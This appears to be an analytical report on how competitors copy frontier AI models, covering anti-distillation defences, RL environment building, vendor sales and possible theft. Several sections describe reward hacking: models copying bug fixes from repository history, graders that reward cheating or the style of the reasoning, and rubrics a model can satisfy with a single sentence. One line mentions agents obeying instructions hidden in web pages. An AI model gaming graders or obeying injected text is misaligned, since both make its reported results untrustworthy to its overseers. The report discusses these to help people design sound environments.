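|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
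| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Teacher loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Teacher loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Teacher loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | not run | not run |

The Qwen students trained on mildly altered traces caught up completely. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, but at that setting the teacher lost 86% of its accuracy, and no customer would pay for such a model.

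Javaheri and colleagues conclude that testing a defence without RL can give a false sense of security. The Qwen result only weakly supports this, because RL without any traces brought the model to 40.3% and good traces added only 0.3 points, so altering the traces could remove almost no benefit.

The Llama student is a better test because unaltered traces raised its score after RL by 3.6 points. The defence still worked after RL in this case, as both sets of altered traces left the student 2 to 3 points below what RL alone achieved. A copier would have done better not to use them.

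Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may have had a worse teacher. That would still protect the lab, but it would substantially degrade the lab's own outputs. In this experiment, settings that lowered the teacher's accuracy by less than 10% had no noticeable effect on the student even before RL, and the researchers doubt that any provider would accept a 10% loss. Savani and colleagues' result, a 9-point drop for the student with a 1-point drop in teacher accuracy, therefore doesn't seem to carry over reliably to other models and questions.

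### Why a batch is more revealing than a request

A provider can also leave its outputs unchanged and try to identify who is copying them. This is hard because a request for a proof with every step written out could come from a mathematician or from someone assembling training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in an issue brief that the common methods of adversarial distillation all have harmless uses too. These methods include asking a model to criticise a chain of thought or explain how it grades answers.

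A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a batch can help. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from a copier. Half of the copier's requests ask for a full solution to a contest problem, while only 5% of other customers' requests do. The chance that any one request for a full solution comes from the copier is then about 1 in 1,000, so blocking all such requests would mostly block honest customers.

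Suppose the provider discovers that 20 requests from different accounts have a common source, perhaps because the accounts share a payment card. If the source is a copier, there is a better than even chance that at least ten of the requests are about contest problems. If the requests are ordinary and independent, the chance is about one in 90 million.

But one customer's requests usually aren't independent. A tutoring company or a university group that tests models might send contest problems all day. A large batch is good evidence of industrial-scale use, but the provider needs other evidence of the customer's purpose, such as the links to rival labs' staff that Anthropic says it found.

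Linking the accounts in time is also hard. Javaheri and colleagues judge from public reports that providers probably recognise campaigns only in hindsight, because the operators spread their requests over many accounts and locations. A ban then stops further collection, but the copier keeps the text it already has. The researchers still consider real-time detection a very important area for research. It could also catch a copier that uses the provider's model to grade its own model's attempts, which altered reasoning traces would do little to prevent.

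Watermarks can help prove copying afterwards. Ma and colleagues had their rewriter plant a secret phrase and a matching response in 10% of the traces, then checked whether student models had learned the connection. With 20 test questions, the check identified students of three models in at least 99% of trials and raised false alarms in at most 2%. A published test like this would make claims such as Bessent's about watermarks in Chinese models much easier to assess. However, the experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether the mark would survive a long RL run.

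### Refusing a whole subject

If the model refuses to answer, the student model has nothing to imitate, and later RL has no copied skill to strengthen. Javaheri and colleagues consider Anthropic's block on cybersecurity questions to Claude Fable 5 a sensible use of refusals. The block reportedly defeated a rival's attempt to use Fable to improve its own model's cyber skills.

Refusing to answer works for a narrow and dangerous subject, but it can't protect reasoning in general. A provider that refused to solve hard mathematics problems would withdraw much of what it sells. Skills also carry over between subjects. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilling advanced coding ability could increase cybersecurity risk, because the student model gains the skill but little or none of the teacher's safety training.

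This protection mainly hinders people who defend computer systems. Someone checking whether a hospital's software has a particular weakness may need to ask the same question as an attacker. The provider could give verified security teams wider access, but then it would have to decide who qualifies and watch those accounts more closely.

### What honest customers lose

Altered text can bother customers more than accuracy scores show. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes ADS answers that were still correct even though the reasoning had switched languages or become meaningless fragments. Its method is designed to keep the text fluent, while the one in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) is designed to make the changes harder to detect.

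ADS also needs careful adjustment. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3B proxy with a 1.5B one and left the strength unchanged, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%. Their figures may understate how much PoE hurts the teacher's performance. They limited the teacher's text to 1,024 tokens, which favours PoE because its traces are often much shorter.

Customers who use agents also lose evidence of why an agent made a mistake. If an agent deletes the wrong files, the record of its actions shows which command it ran, but the customer may need its reasoning to learn whether it misread an instruction or followed one hidden in a web page. According to leaked source code that Libon and colleagues cite, the service behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarises the reasoning between tool calls. The service could also silently add invented tools to the model's instructions, which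 Libon and colleagues classify as another defence against distillation.

Allouah and colleagues tested how easily a reader could check altered reasoning. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score traces from 1 to 5 on whether each step was identifiable, relevant and checkable. Its scores agreed well with a human's on the 30 traces they compared. PoE produced more high-scoring traces than ADS and stayed closer to the undefended teacher. These were mathematics problems, where a reader can recalculate each step, so the results are little evidence of whether a reader could reconstruct an agent's reasons for deleting a file.

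A provider that shows customers only summaries or rewritten traces can keep the originals and search them for signs of deception or misuse, as OpenAI wanted to do with o1. But ADS and PoE change the tokens as the model writes them. If the provider applies them to the hidden trace, no unaltered original exists, and its safety staff have to read the altered reasoning.

For a customer, however, a rewritten trace is more misleading than one produced with ADS or PoE, which may be badly written but is the text that led to the answer. The rewriter may even have corrected the answer. A customer who sees only the rewritten trace has to trust the developer's account of what went wrong, unless the developer gives an independent auditor access to the original.

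These protections can also hinder researchers, whose normal work can resemble a distillation campaign. A group that measures how well models reason may use a script to send thousands of hard problems and ask for full solutions. If the provider blocks the group or secretly alters the model's answers, the measurements will be incomplete or wrong. The Frontier Model Forum therefore asks for countermeasures that don't impede legitimate research.

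### Raising the price of copying

These measures can be worthwhile even if they don't stop copying completely. A copier will compare the lab's text with its next-best source of training data, such as a downloadable model or its own RL. The lab benefits if its text becomes more expensive, slower to obtain or less useful for training than that alternative. Even a delay of a few weeks can matter when new models appear every few months.

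ADS does poorly by this standard. Savani and colleagues estimate that, with a proxy half the teacher's size, it doubles the computation needed to generate text. Experiments by Libon and colleagues suggest that, at mild settings, a copier can compensate by roughly doubling its queries. If copiers account for 1% of the traffic, the provider would have to double its computation for everyone to make those copiers double their queries. A much smaller proxy would reduce the added computation. Applying ADS only to suspicious accounts would also reduce it, but any honest customers among them would get worse answers without knowing why.

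Detection shifts more of the burden onto copiers. A copier that loses its accounts has to replace them, pay intermediaries and slow down its requests, while most honest customers notice nothing. Narrow refusals are also worthwhile when withholding a dangerous skill matters more than the lost business.

The main argument against relying on higher costs is that text may not be the copier's largest expense. Javaheri and colleagues describe RL as the part of post-training that uses the most computation, so a lab that can afford a long RL run may hardly notice a higher bill for text. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence can do more harm than good if it makes a provider feel safer than it is. This is a particular danger with altered text, because the provider can measure the damage to its own model but not to the copier's.

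## What does a copier gain from environments and graders, and what must it already have?

A copier that has a rival's environments doesn't have to query the rival's model, so hidden traces, altered text and account bans don't affect it. The environments include no worked solutions, but they can contain a lot of know-how, because their builders had to decide which tasks are worth practising, how hard they should be, which tools the model gets and what counts as success.

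### A bug with hidden tests

A coding task is usually built from a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. The builder restores the code as it was before an accepted bug fix, describes the bug to the model, and withholds the tests that came with the fix. An attempt succeeds if those tests pass.

Most pull requests are unsuitable as coding tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a public pipeline that started with 450,000 pull requests and kept 21,336, or under 5%. It discarded changes with poor descriptions or no tests, then ran the tests before and after the original fix. At least one test had to fail beforehand, every failing test had to pass afterwards, and no other test could break. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a successor to V3, describes a similar check that reduced millions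 of candidates to 24,667 coding tasks. A copier that gets the finished set skips this sorting and the work of installing each project so that its tests run.

A model can cheat even when the tests are hidden. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named robustness against reward hacking as a key measure of quality, and one gave the example of a model that finds the fix in later versions in the repository's history. A model with internet access might also download a newer release with the bug fixed. The builder has to block these routes, watch many attempts for unexpected tricks, and then block those too.

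*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek sets network rules for each task. In the paper's sample code, the model can reach the main Python package index but not the JavaScript one. A finished environment can include such precautions, so the copier benefits from them without having seen the failures that made them necessary.

### An office task with a rubric

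*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates office tasks automatically. In one, a company needs a supplier of shipping cartons. The model gets a demand forecast, the suppliers' quotations and cost rules, and has to produce a cost comparison and a recommendation. The discount depends on the quantity ordered, so the files must agree about quantities and prices.

Generated files often contradict each other. Zeng and colleagues therefore have a separate model try each task and report anything that makes it impossible to finish, such as a missing freight charge of $0.15 per carton for one supplier. A repair adds the charge but leaves out the comparison of suppliers, since the model being trained should learn to do that itself. Another check makes sure the repair hasn't removed the difficult part of the task.

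No simple test can show whether the recommendation is good. For tasks like this, companies that sell environments often hire experts, such as management consultants, to write a rubric, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. A hypothetical rubric for the carton task might award three points for using the correct price tiers, three for adding freight to each quotation, two for ranking the suppliers correctly and two for a recommendation that a manager could act on. A careless version might give the freight points to any answer that "considers freight costs", which a model could earn with one sentence and no arithmetic. Experts help partly by knowing which mistakes would matter in practice and wording the rubric so that a model can't make them and still get the points.

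Realistic tools matter as well. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many builders "vibe code a buggy website", meaning they have a model write it and don't check the result carefully. If the save button in a copied spreadsheet program doesn't work, a model trained on it may learn to avoid saving.

### Difficulty depends on the model

A task's difficulty depends on the model attempting it, so builders can't set one level that suits every model. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek had an agent create environments for jobs such as planning a trip under a tight budget. On a sample of 50 tasks, DeepSeek's own V3.2-Exp succeeded in 12% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 34% and GPT-5 in 62%. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, so the set suits that model. A weaker model might fail most of the tasks, and a stronger one would soon have little left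 to learn from them.

*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) shows how widely task difficulty can vary. Its method makes command-line tasks harder in successive rounds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass@4 fell from 90% on first-round tasks to 2.5% on fifteenth-round tasks.

The rival's tasks may be too hard for a copier that is behind. The rival chose tasks that its own model could only just solve, and the copier's model may hardly ever solve them.

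### A base model that sometimes succeeds

If a model solves a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a group of 64 attempts is $1-(1-p)^{64}$. For a success rate of 0.1%, this is $1 - 0.999^{64} \approx 6\%$, so about 94% of groups contain no success and give the model nothing to learn from.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 64 with at least one success | Attempts needed, on average, to get one such group |
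|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 1,032 |
| 1% | 47% | 135 |
| 2% | 73% | 88 |
| 5% | 96% | 66 |

If the copier's model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts and the rival's on 5%, the copier needs about 16 times as many attempts to get each useful group. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

That starting rate has to come from the base model, perhaps with some distillation first, because the environment does nothing to raise it. Making a strong base model is a huge undertaking. DeepSeek trained the one behind *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) on 45 trillion tokens. A copier can download a base model instead, if a good enough one is available.

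The model also has to use the environment's tools correctly before it can succeed at any task. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a review of the field by Jiaxin Zhang (2026), cites a project on command-line tasks in which RL barely improved a small model that hadn't been fine-tuned first. RL helped much more after fine-tuning on examples in the right format.

### Computing power, sandboxes and a run that doesn't crash

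The best public record of what else a copier needs comes from Prime Intellect, a company that publishes environments and training software. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a base model from the Chinese lab Z.ai in openly available environments. Its position was much like that of a copier with somebody else's tasks, except that it had permission and had built much of the software itself.

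Each RL step involved 16 attempts at each of 256 problems and took about 1,500 seconds on 480 Nvidia H200 chips. That is 200 GPU-hours per step, or about 3 GPU-minutes per attempt. At this rate, one useful group would take about 50 GPU-hours at a success rate of 0.1%, compared with about 4 at 2%. The whole project, including fine-tuning and side experiments, used 512 chips for two months.

Nearly three quarters of the chips in the RL run only generated attempts, or rollouts. ChinaTalk cites a similar figure from another study, that rollouts take over 70% of the time in RL post-training, and argues that copiers save much of this time by buying environments that American labs have already tested. Copiers would save some time by avoiding attempts at broken tasks, but they still have to run every useful attempt on their own models, so the 70% figure is a poor measure of how much they would save.

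Each attempt at a task with tools needs its own sandbox, an isolated computer or part of one, because the model changes files and could damage anything it shares. Senghaas and colleagues ran over 4,000 sandboxes at once for programming problems. Standard software for managing them delayed each command by up to 2.5 seconds, which could add more than eight minutes to an attempt that used all 200 permitted turns, so the team had to write its own system.

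DeepSeek works on a much larger scale. According to Huang and colleagues, one job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and a single unit of the platform has run about 380,000 at once on some 160 machines. This is possible because each sandbox is idle most of the time, while the model writes its next command. But its files and running programs stay in memory meanwhile, and the platform must preserve them if another job takes the GPUs partway through an attempt.

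RL can also fail for reasons unrelated to the tasks. Labs use one program to generate the model's attempts and another to update the model, and the two can compute different probabilities from the same parameters. If the first program gave a token a probability of 10% and the second gives it 4%, the ratio is 0.4, and training on many such tokens can push the model in the wrong direction. Senghaas and colleagues ignored tokens with a ratio outside 0.5 to 5, because otherwise a run could crash after several days. DeepSeek had a related problem with models that use only part of the network for each token, because the two programs could pick different parts. It now records the parts used during generation and uses the same ones during training. A copier won't find these fixes in an environment, but DeepSeek and Prime Intellect have published theirs.

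Finally, a copier needs a schedule for which problems to train on and when. Senghaas and colleagues sorted problems into easy, normal and hard pools by how often the model solved them, adjusted how many came from each pool, and stopped using any problem that the model always solved. A copier has to keep measuring how often its own model solves each problem as training proceeds. A rival's difficulty ratings are only a rough guide. Jiaxin Zhang cites a study of coding tasks in which such ratings predicted whether a model could solve a task but not how much the task improved training.

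### Do better environments produce better models?

The cleanest evidence comes from *Envs-FORGE* (2026), which compares ways of generating command-line environments. Each method supplied exactly 100 verified environments for RL, at a similar cost in generated text, so the results mainly reflect the quality of the environments rather than their number:

| Test | Before RL | Best of the other methods | Envs-FORGE |
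|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench core | 40.0% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 23.0% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.4% | 75.8% | 77.1% |

On the first test, the best of the other methods gained 6.8 of the 9.2 points, and better environments added 2.4. The added gains are small, but they appear on all three tests. Envs-FORGE also improved models of four sizes, by 6.8 points for the smallest (4B parameters) and 9.2 for the largest (35B). A hundred environments can evidently be useful, at least when the model already solves a fair number of similar tasks.

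*DeepSeek-V3.2* tests whether the kind of environment matters. DeepSeek took a fine-tuned version of V3.2 and trained it with RL only on 4,417 tasks it had generated, in 1,827 environments. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use whose environments and tools it had not seen in RL. V3.2-Exp, which had been trained with RL only on code and search, did not improve in this way. DeepSeek plots the gains without stating their exact size, and V3.2-Exp was an earlier model rather than a matched copy. Still, the result is good evidence that extra RL on code doesn't automatically teach a model to use other tools.

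The INTELLECT-3 results are impressive but harder to interpret. Z.ai had also post-trained the same base model, and Prime Intellect's version beat Z.ai's on all six tests in the comparison. It scored 90.8% against 84.6% on AIME 2024 and 69.3% against 61.5% on LiveCodeBench. Its lead was smaller on the science questions of GPQA, at 74.4% against 73.3%. The RL stage used about 73,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and web research, plus software repairs. But before RL, the team fine-tuned the model on about 6 million examples, including many reasoning traces from a later version of R1. Scores rose during RL, so the environments and computing power together helped. No experiment shows what either would have done without the other, or how much the traces contributed.

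The same problem affects claims about the largest labs. DeepSeek credits V3.2's reasoning gains to more computing power for RL, which cost over 10% as much as pre-training, but it also trained the model on about 85,000 agent tasks. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attribute 18 months of progress to post-training and more RL computing power alone. They also report that OpenAI bought large amounts of training data and tasks in the same period, so we can't tell whether the computing power or the purchases mattered more. They believe purchased environments "played a huge part" in the improvement of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, which is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it.

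*WorkFactory* measures the effects of task quality and teacher quality separately, although it uses fine-tuning on a teacher's attempts instead of RL. Better planning and repair of the environments raised the student's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, by 81 points. On the usual scale, the student would win about 61% of comparisons against the version without these improvements. Switching to a stronger teacher on the same tasks added 235 points, or about a 79% win rate. Good office environments therefore help a copier that plans to imitate, but a good teacher can help much more. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the same is true of RL, where the copier needs no teacher.

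### Solved tasks and flawed graders

Environments stop being useful once the model always solves their tasks, and adding more of the same kind also helps less and less. In Agent-World, a project described by Jiaxin Zhang, the average score across four areas roughly doubled as the number of environments rose from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off. A copier that gets thousands of similar environments may therefore gain little more than one that gets a well-chosen few hundred.

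A flawed grader is worse than a useless one because it can reward the wrong behavior. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the software bug. One attempt repairs the code, another copies the repair from the repository's history, and six fail. If the grader checks only whether the tests pass, both successful attempts get the advantage of +1.73 calculated earlier, and training encourages the copying as strongly as the repair.

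If cheating is easier than solving the task, the model may soon cheat in most of its successful attempts. With an honest success rate of 2% and a cheating rate of 10%, five out of six rewarded attempts are cheats, and each update makes cheating more common. The effect can be especially strong on hard tasks, where successes are rare. A single success in a group of 64 gets an advantage of about +7.9, so one cheat can greatly influence the update. The copier's scores will rise during training while its model gets no better at repairing code.

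Senghaas and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their rule-based checker rejected a noticeable number of correct mathematics answers, so they had a second model review every answer the checker marked wrong. This recovers correct answers in an unusual format, but it also gives the model being trained another grader to exploit. According to Jiaxin Zhang, one study found that graders that read an agent's attempt without running the code could respond to the style of the reasoning rather than to whether the repair worked.

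A grader that worked for a rival may not be safe for a copier to use. The copier's model may find a loophole early in training that the rival's model never found.

### Are environments the main advantage?

Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck, because more computing power is largely wasted without good tasks to use it on. The DeepSeek experiment supports this for skills that code and search don't teach. If environments are the bottleneck, a leading lab's collection could be its most valuable secret, and a copier that obtained it would avoid much expert work and trial and error.

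The opposing view is that a competent lab can make its own environments, while a strong base model and thousands of chips are much harder to get. *Agent World Model* (2026) notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba had described methods for generating environments but released neither the software nor the results. The paper presents its own method, which produced 1,000 environments for activities such as shopping and travel. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports generating long command-line tasks for about $1.08 per accepted task. The cost is low partly because the method starts from existing environments. The researchers measured how long and involved the tasks were, which doesn't establish how much a model would learn from them.

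Which view is right probably depends on the subject. For mathematics and programming contests, good problems are public and answers are easy to check. INTELLECT-3, trained without any secret environments, did better on AIME than Z.ai's own version of the same base model, so the base model and computing power probably matter more than secret environments in these subjects. Environments for office work or specialised software need consistent files, tools that behave like the real ones, and an expert-written rubric that resists cheating, so a rival's finished environments could save a copier much more time there.

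In either case, the copier must already have a capable model and enough compute to use what it gets. A company like DeepSeek, which has its own base models and can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, could quickly start training on a rival's environments. A start-up with the same files, a weak model and a few dozen GPUs would spend most of its money on attempts that all fail.

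## How can a rival get hold of environments and graders?

A copier that has a capable base model and enough chips can buy environments from the companies that build them, download public collections, or steal a lab's private ones. It can also use the rival's model to write tasks and grade attempts, which shares some features with distillation. Purchases are the best documented of these methods, although much of the evidence is second-hand.

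### Buying from the same suppliers

American labs get many of their environments from outside companies, some of which also sell to Chinese labs. ChinaTalk reported on 11 November 2026 that American companies were selling Chinese labs roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including environments, and that at least nine companies were involved. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) lists them as Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible.

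The half billion is an estimate of what the six largest Chinese labs spend each year on American data labelling of every kind, and Forbes gave no separate figure for environments. Forbes got the estimate from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The nine companies on ChinaTalk's list did different kinds of work, and ChinaTalk had better evidence for some than for others, so being on the list doesn't mean a company sold environments.

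Two companies' revenues give a rough check on the estimated total. AfterQuery reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) puts the Chinese share of Mercor's second-quarter revenue at about 2%. Mercor reached an annual revenue rate of $2 billion around that time, so its Chinese revenue was at most about $10 million for the quarter, or $40 million a year. Together, the two companies' Chinese revenue would be about $90 million a year, less than a fifth of the estimate. Surge, Turing and the others would have to make up the rest, which is possible, but nobody has published figures that show it.

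The most specific evidence of an environment sale concerns Mercor and Alibaba. ChinaTalk saw data indicating that Mercor sold Alibaba environments for software engineering, and an anonymous source at a Chinese lab said the lab buys from Mercor. Forbes had already described messages between Mercor and an Alibaba employee about purchases, but couldn't say what Alibaba bought.

The evidence on Surge is weaker. Kourabi and Patel wrote only that they "think" Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, quotes their sentence without that qualifier, though he introduces it as something experts have speculated about. ChinaTalk also found possible signs that Tencent is a Surge customer.

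ChinaTalk uses slide decks to show how buying environments differs from distillation. A copier can collect good decks from a rival's model, or it can buy a working imitation of PowerPoint with a rubric for scoring the decks its own model makes. ChinaTalk adds that the rival's decks are good partly because of the environments the rival used to train its model, so a copier that distills benefits from those environments without seeing them.

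### Prices

Barber and Denain collected prices in their interviews and from earlier reporting:

| Purchase | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with a vendor | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

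These are small sums for a large lab. A thousand tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. Mechanize, a company that builds coding environments, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing power per task during RL, or $2.4 million for the thousand. The tasks cost less than the computing power needed to train on them, so a faulty task can waste more money in computing power than the lab saved by buying a cheaper one.

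The prices also show how much a Chinese lab could buy even if environments make up only a small part of its spending. If a tenth of the reported half billion went on tasks at $2,000 each, it would pay for 25,000 of them a year. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train V3.2. (The one-tenth is a guess for the sake of the calculation.)

In an example published by Mercor, a large Qwen model was trained on 1,928 tasks prepared by Mercor's specialists, and its pass@1 on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would cost about $0.4 million to $3.9 million. Mercor has an obvious interest in reporting good results. Qwen is Alibaba's model family, but Mercor's guide doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba.

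### What exclusivity buys

Selling the same environment to another customer costs the vendor almost nothing. ChinaTalk also points out that an environment loses value as models improve, so the vendor has a reason to sell it quickly to as many customers as possible. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a Bosnian summary of the Forbes investigation, describes off-the-shelf data sets that vendors sell to several buyers at a high profit margin.

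A lab that wants to keep an environment from its rivals must pay the vendor to forgo selling it to them. A premium of 4 to 5 times the ordinary price is about what the vendor would earn from four or five ordinary customers. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese labs have bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products work. They can do this only where the American lab didn't pay the premium.

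It is unclear how often the American labs pay for exclusivity. Kourabi and Patel write that most of the small environment companies sell under exclusive contracts, and that Anthropic is often a new company's first customer under such a contract. The off-the-shelf sets that Forbes describes come from a market that includes much larger data companies. The two accounts can both be right if labs pay for exclusivity on unusual environments and buy ordinary ones without it.

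Exclusivity doesn't cover what the vendor's staff have learned. If they spent months finding out how models cheat in one imitation of PowerPoint, they can avoid the same loopholes when they build another for a different customer. ChinaTalk quotes Surge's website as offering "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". A second buyer could therefore get much of the benefit without the same files.

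The only sure way for a lab to keep rivals from buying an environment is to build it itself. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs were doing "substantially more in-housing", and the two give confidentiality and avoiding vendors' profit margins as reasons.

### The vendors and the law

Some vendors declined to comment to Forbes and others said they don't disclose their customers, so much of the public defence of the trade has come from elsewhere. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls the sales normal business and argues that each country has something to offer, with American companies stronger in expert work and Chinese ones in cheap basic labelling. It also warns that cutting ties would make American companies look unreliable to other foreign customers. This is a fair point about the vendors' interests, but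 it doesn't answer the American critics' complaint that the expert work helps Chinese labs catch up.

The vendors' largest customers may matter more to them. Michael McCaul, a former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has warned vendors to stop working for China if they want American government contracts. Surge has worked with the Air Force and the Army. Mercor could easily stop working for China because it would lose only 2% of its revenue, while AfterQuery would lose half.

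For now, the sales appear to be mostly legal. Dagher writes that virtually no laws govern them, since the Justice Department's restrictions on selling bulk data to China cover only data that relates to individuals. He proposes banning direct sales to listed Chinese AI developers and making vendors check who owns their other customers. He thinks this would be easier to enforce than a similar rule for chatbots, because a vendor has a handful of well-known customers while an AI service has millions. But an environment is a set of files, so a permitted buyer could pass it on much more easily than a shipment of chips. Dagher accepts that some data would still reach China but argues that raising the price is worthwhile anyway.

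A ban would matter more because China has few comparable suppliers. The newsletter Interconnect says that China has no full-fledged data industry to serve its labs, and that some labs distill American models because they lack data. If so, a ban could push more labs towards distillation. It could also help Chinese vendors grow. Investors evidently expect such growth, since Osawa's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* reports a $1 billion valuation for a company with just $30 million in orders.

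### Free collections

A copier doesn't have to pay for coding and mathematics tasks, because researchers and companies have released many of them. The two largest coding sources that Kourabi and Patel describe are SWE-rebench and SWE-smith. SWE-rebench, the strict public pipeline described earlier, uses real bug fixes, while SWE-smith adds bugs to working projects. SWE-smith can add a subtle error using a model, flip a condition in the code automatically, undo an old fix, or combine several small bugs into a harder one. It keeps a new bug only if the bug makes at least one existing test fail.

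Creating artificial bugs gets around the shortage of good bug fixes, because one installed project can supply many tasks. But these bugs may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. Kourabi and Patel expect that leading labs combine both methods and apply them to private code.

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-3, runs a public exchange called the Environments Hub. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Prime Intellect researcher Will Brown compares the hub to GitHub, the site where programmers share code, because it gives people examples to build on. Prime Intellect pays people to contribute some of the environments. Barber and Denain found that the paid projects included well-known benchmarks, textbook questions, the use of outside tools, and a contest to train a small language model quickly.

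These collections are useful for a copier that is starting out, but they have several gaps:

- **Office software.** Companies that pay for detailed imitations and expert rubrics have little reason to give them away.
- **Unseen problems.** A public project's bug fixes are on the web, so a model may have read the solution during its first stage of training. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their private code, which avoids this problem.
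- **Independent tests.** A benchmark that a lab uses for training no longer tells it how well the model handles new problems.
- **The rival's choices.** A public collection doesn't show which tasks a leading lab used, in what order, or which ones it tried and dropped.

More tasks of the same kind won't fill these gaps. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay on beren.io, argues that getting a model's first few successes is rarely what holds RL back. It says the more common obstacles are too little variety in the environments, reward hacking and grader mistakes, and concludes that losing access to Western models wouldn't do much harm to Chinese labs' RL. That conclusion is more plausible for mathematics and code than for office work, where a lab that lost both the models and the American vendors would have few other sources of environments and graders.

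### Theft and leaks

A thief could get the environments that a lab built for itself, which neither vendors nor public collections offer. The lab's records might be even more useful, because they could show which tasks improved the model and which graders it learned to exploit.

The accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other Chinese labs mostly concern text they obtained from American models, not files taken from an American lab. But Jacob Coxon, who researched pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said on a podcast that China already has spies at both companies. He put his confidence at 90%, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, a Romanian report on the interview. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the remarks irresponsible.

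Coxon's claim is not evidence that anyone has stolen a set of environments. In the remarks that Antena 3 quotes, he doesn't name a spy, a date or anything stolen. His work at the labs makes his opinion worth hearing, but a pre-training researcher wouldn't necessarily know the results of a spying investigation. Even if he is right, a spy might be after the model's parameters or the lab's plans instead.

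Leaks of other material aren't evidence of this either. For example, Libon and colleagues cite the leaked Claude Code source for how a product handles the model's reasoning, but that source is a different kind of file from the tasks and graders used to train the model.

Environments and graders could leak to a rival because many people outside a lab see part of its training material. Contractors design tasks, write the expected solutions and sometimes specify the rewards. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. Most environment companies have fewer than 20 employees, so they are unlikely to be as secure as a leading lab. Besides the files it holds, a vendor may also know the current weaknesses of a lab's models, because labs come back to request tasks that address them.

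Labs take this risk seriously. Scale AI was once one of their largest suppliers, with revenue of over $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several labs largely stopped using it because they didn't want Meta to see which data they wanted most. Kourabi and Patel don't say that Meta obtained any rival's environments.

### When the rival's model supplies the reward

A copier can get tasks and grading by prompting the rival's model, without buying or stealing them. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against rubrics, which made Claude the reward model, or grader, for DeepSeek's RL. It also said that the labs it had caught wanted either good responses to train on or "tens of thousands of unique tasks" for RL.

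OpenAI described a similar change in its February memo to Congress. In a passage quoted in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026), OpenAI said that Chinese groups had moved beyond extracting chains of thought to multi-stage pipelines that combine generating new training data, cleaning it, and training that rewards preferred answers. OpenAI doesn't say in that passage how much of this work its own models did.

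Using a model in this way blurs the line between distillation and RL. In the carton-supplier task from earlier, suppose the copier's model writes four reports and Claude scores them 8, 5, 5 and 2 out of ten. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.12, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The copier's model becomes more likely to write reports like the best one and less likely to write reports like the worst. It receives only the four scores from Claude, so it never learns to reproduce anything Claude wrote.

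This is RL in that the model learns from its own attempts. But as in distillation, the copier depends on the rival's service, and the rival can cut it off. Hiding the chain of thought doesn't protect the rival, because the copier wants only the score.

The line between the two routes becomes even less clear if the copier saves the scores and trains a grader to predict them, because it has distilled Claude's judgement rather than Claude's reasoning. The new grader can mark any number of attempts without further use of Claude, although it will inherit Claude's mistakes and add some of its own.

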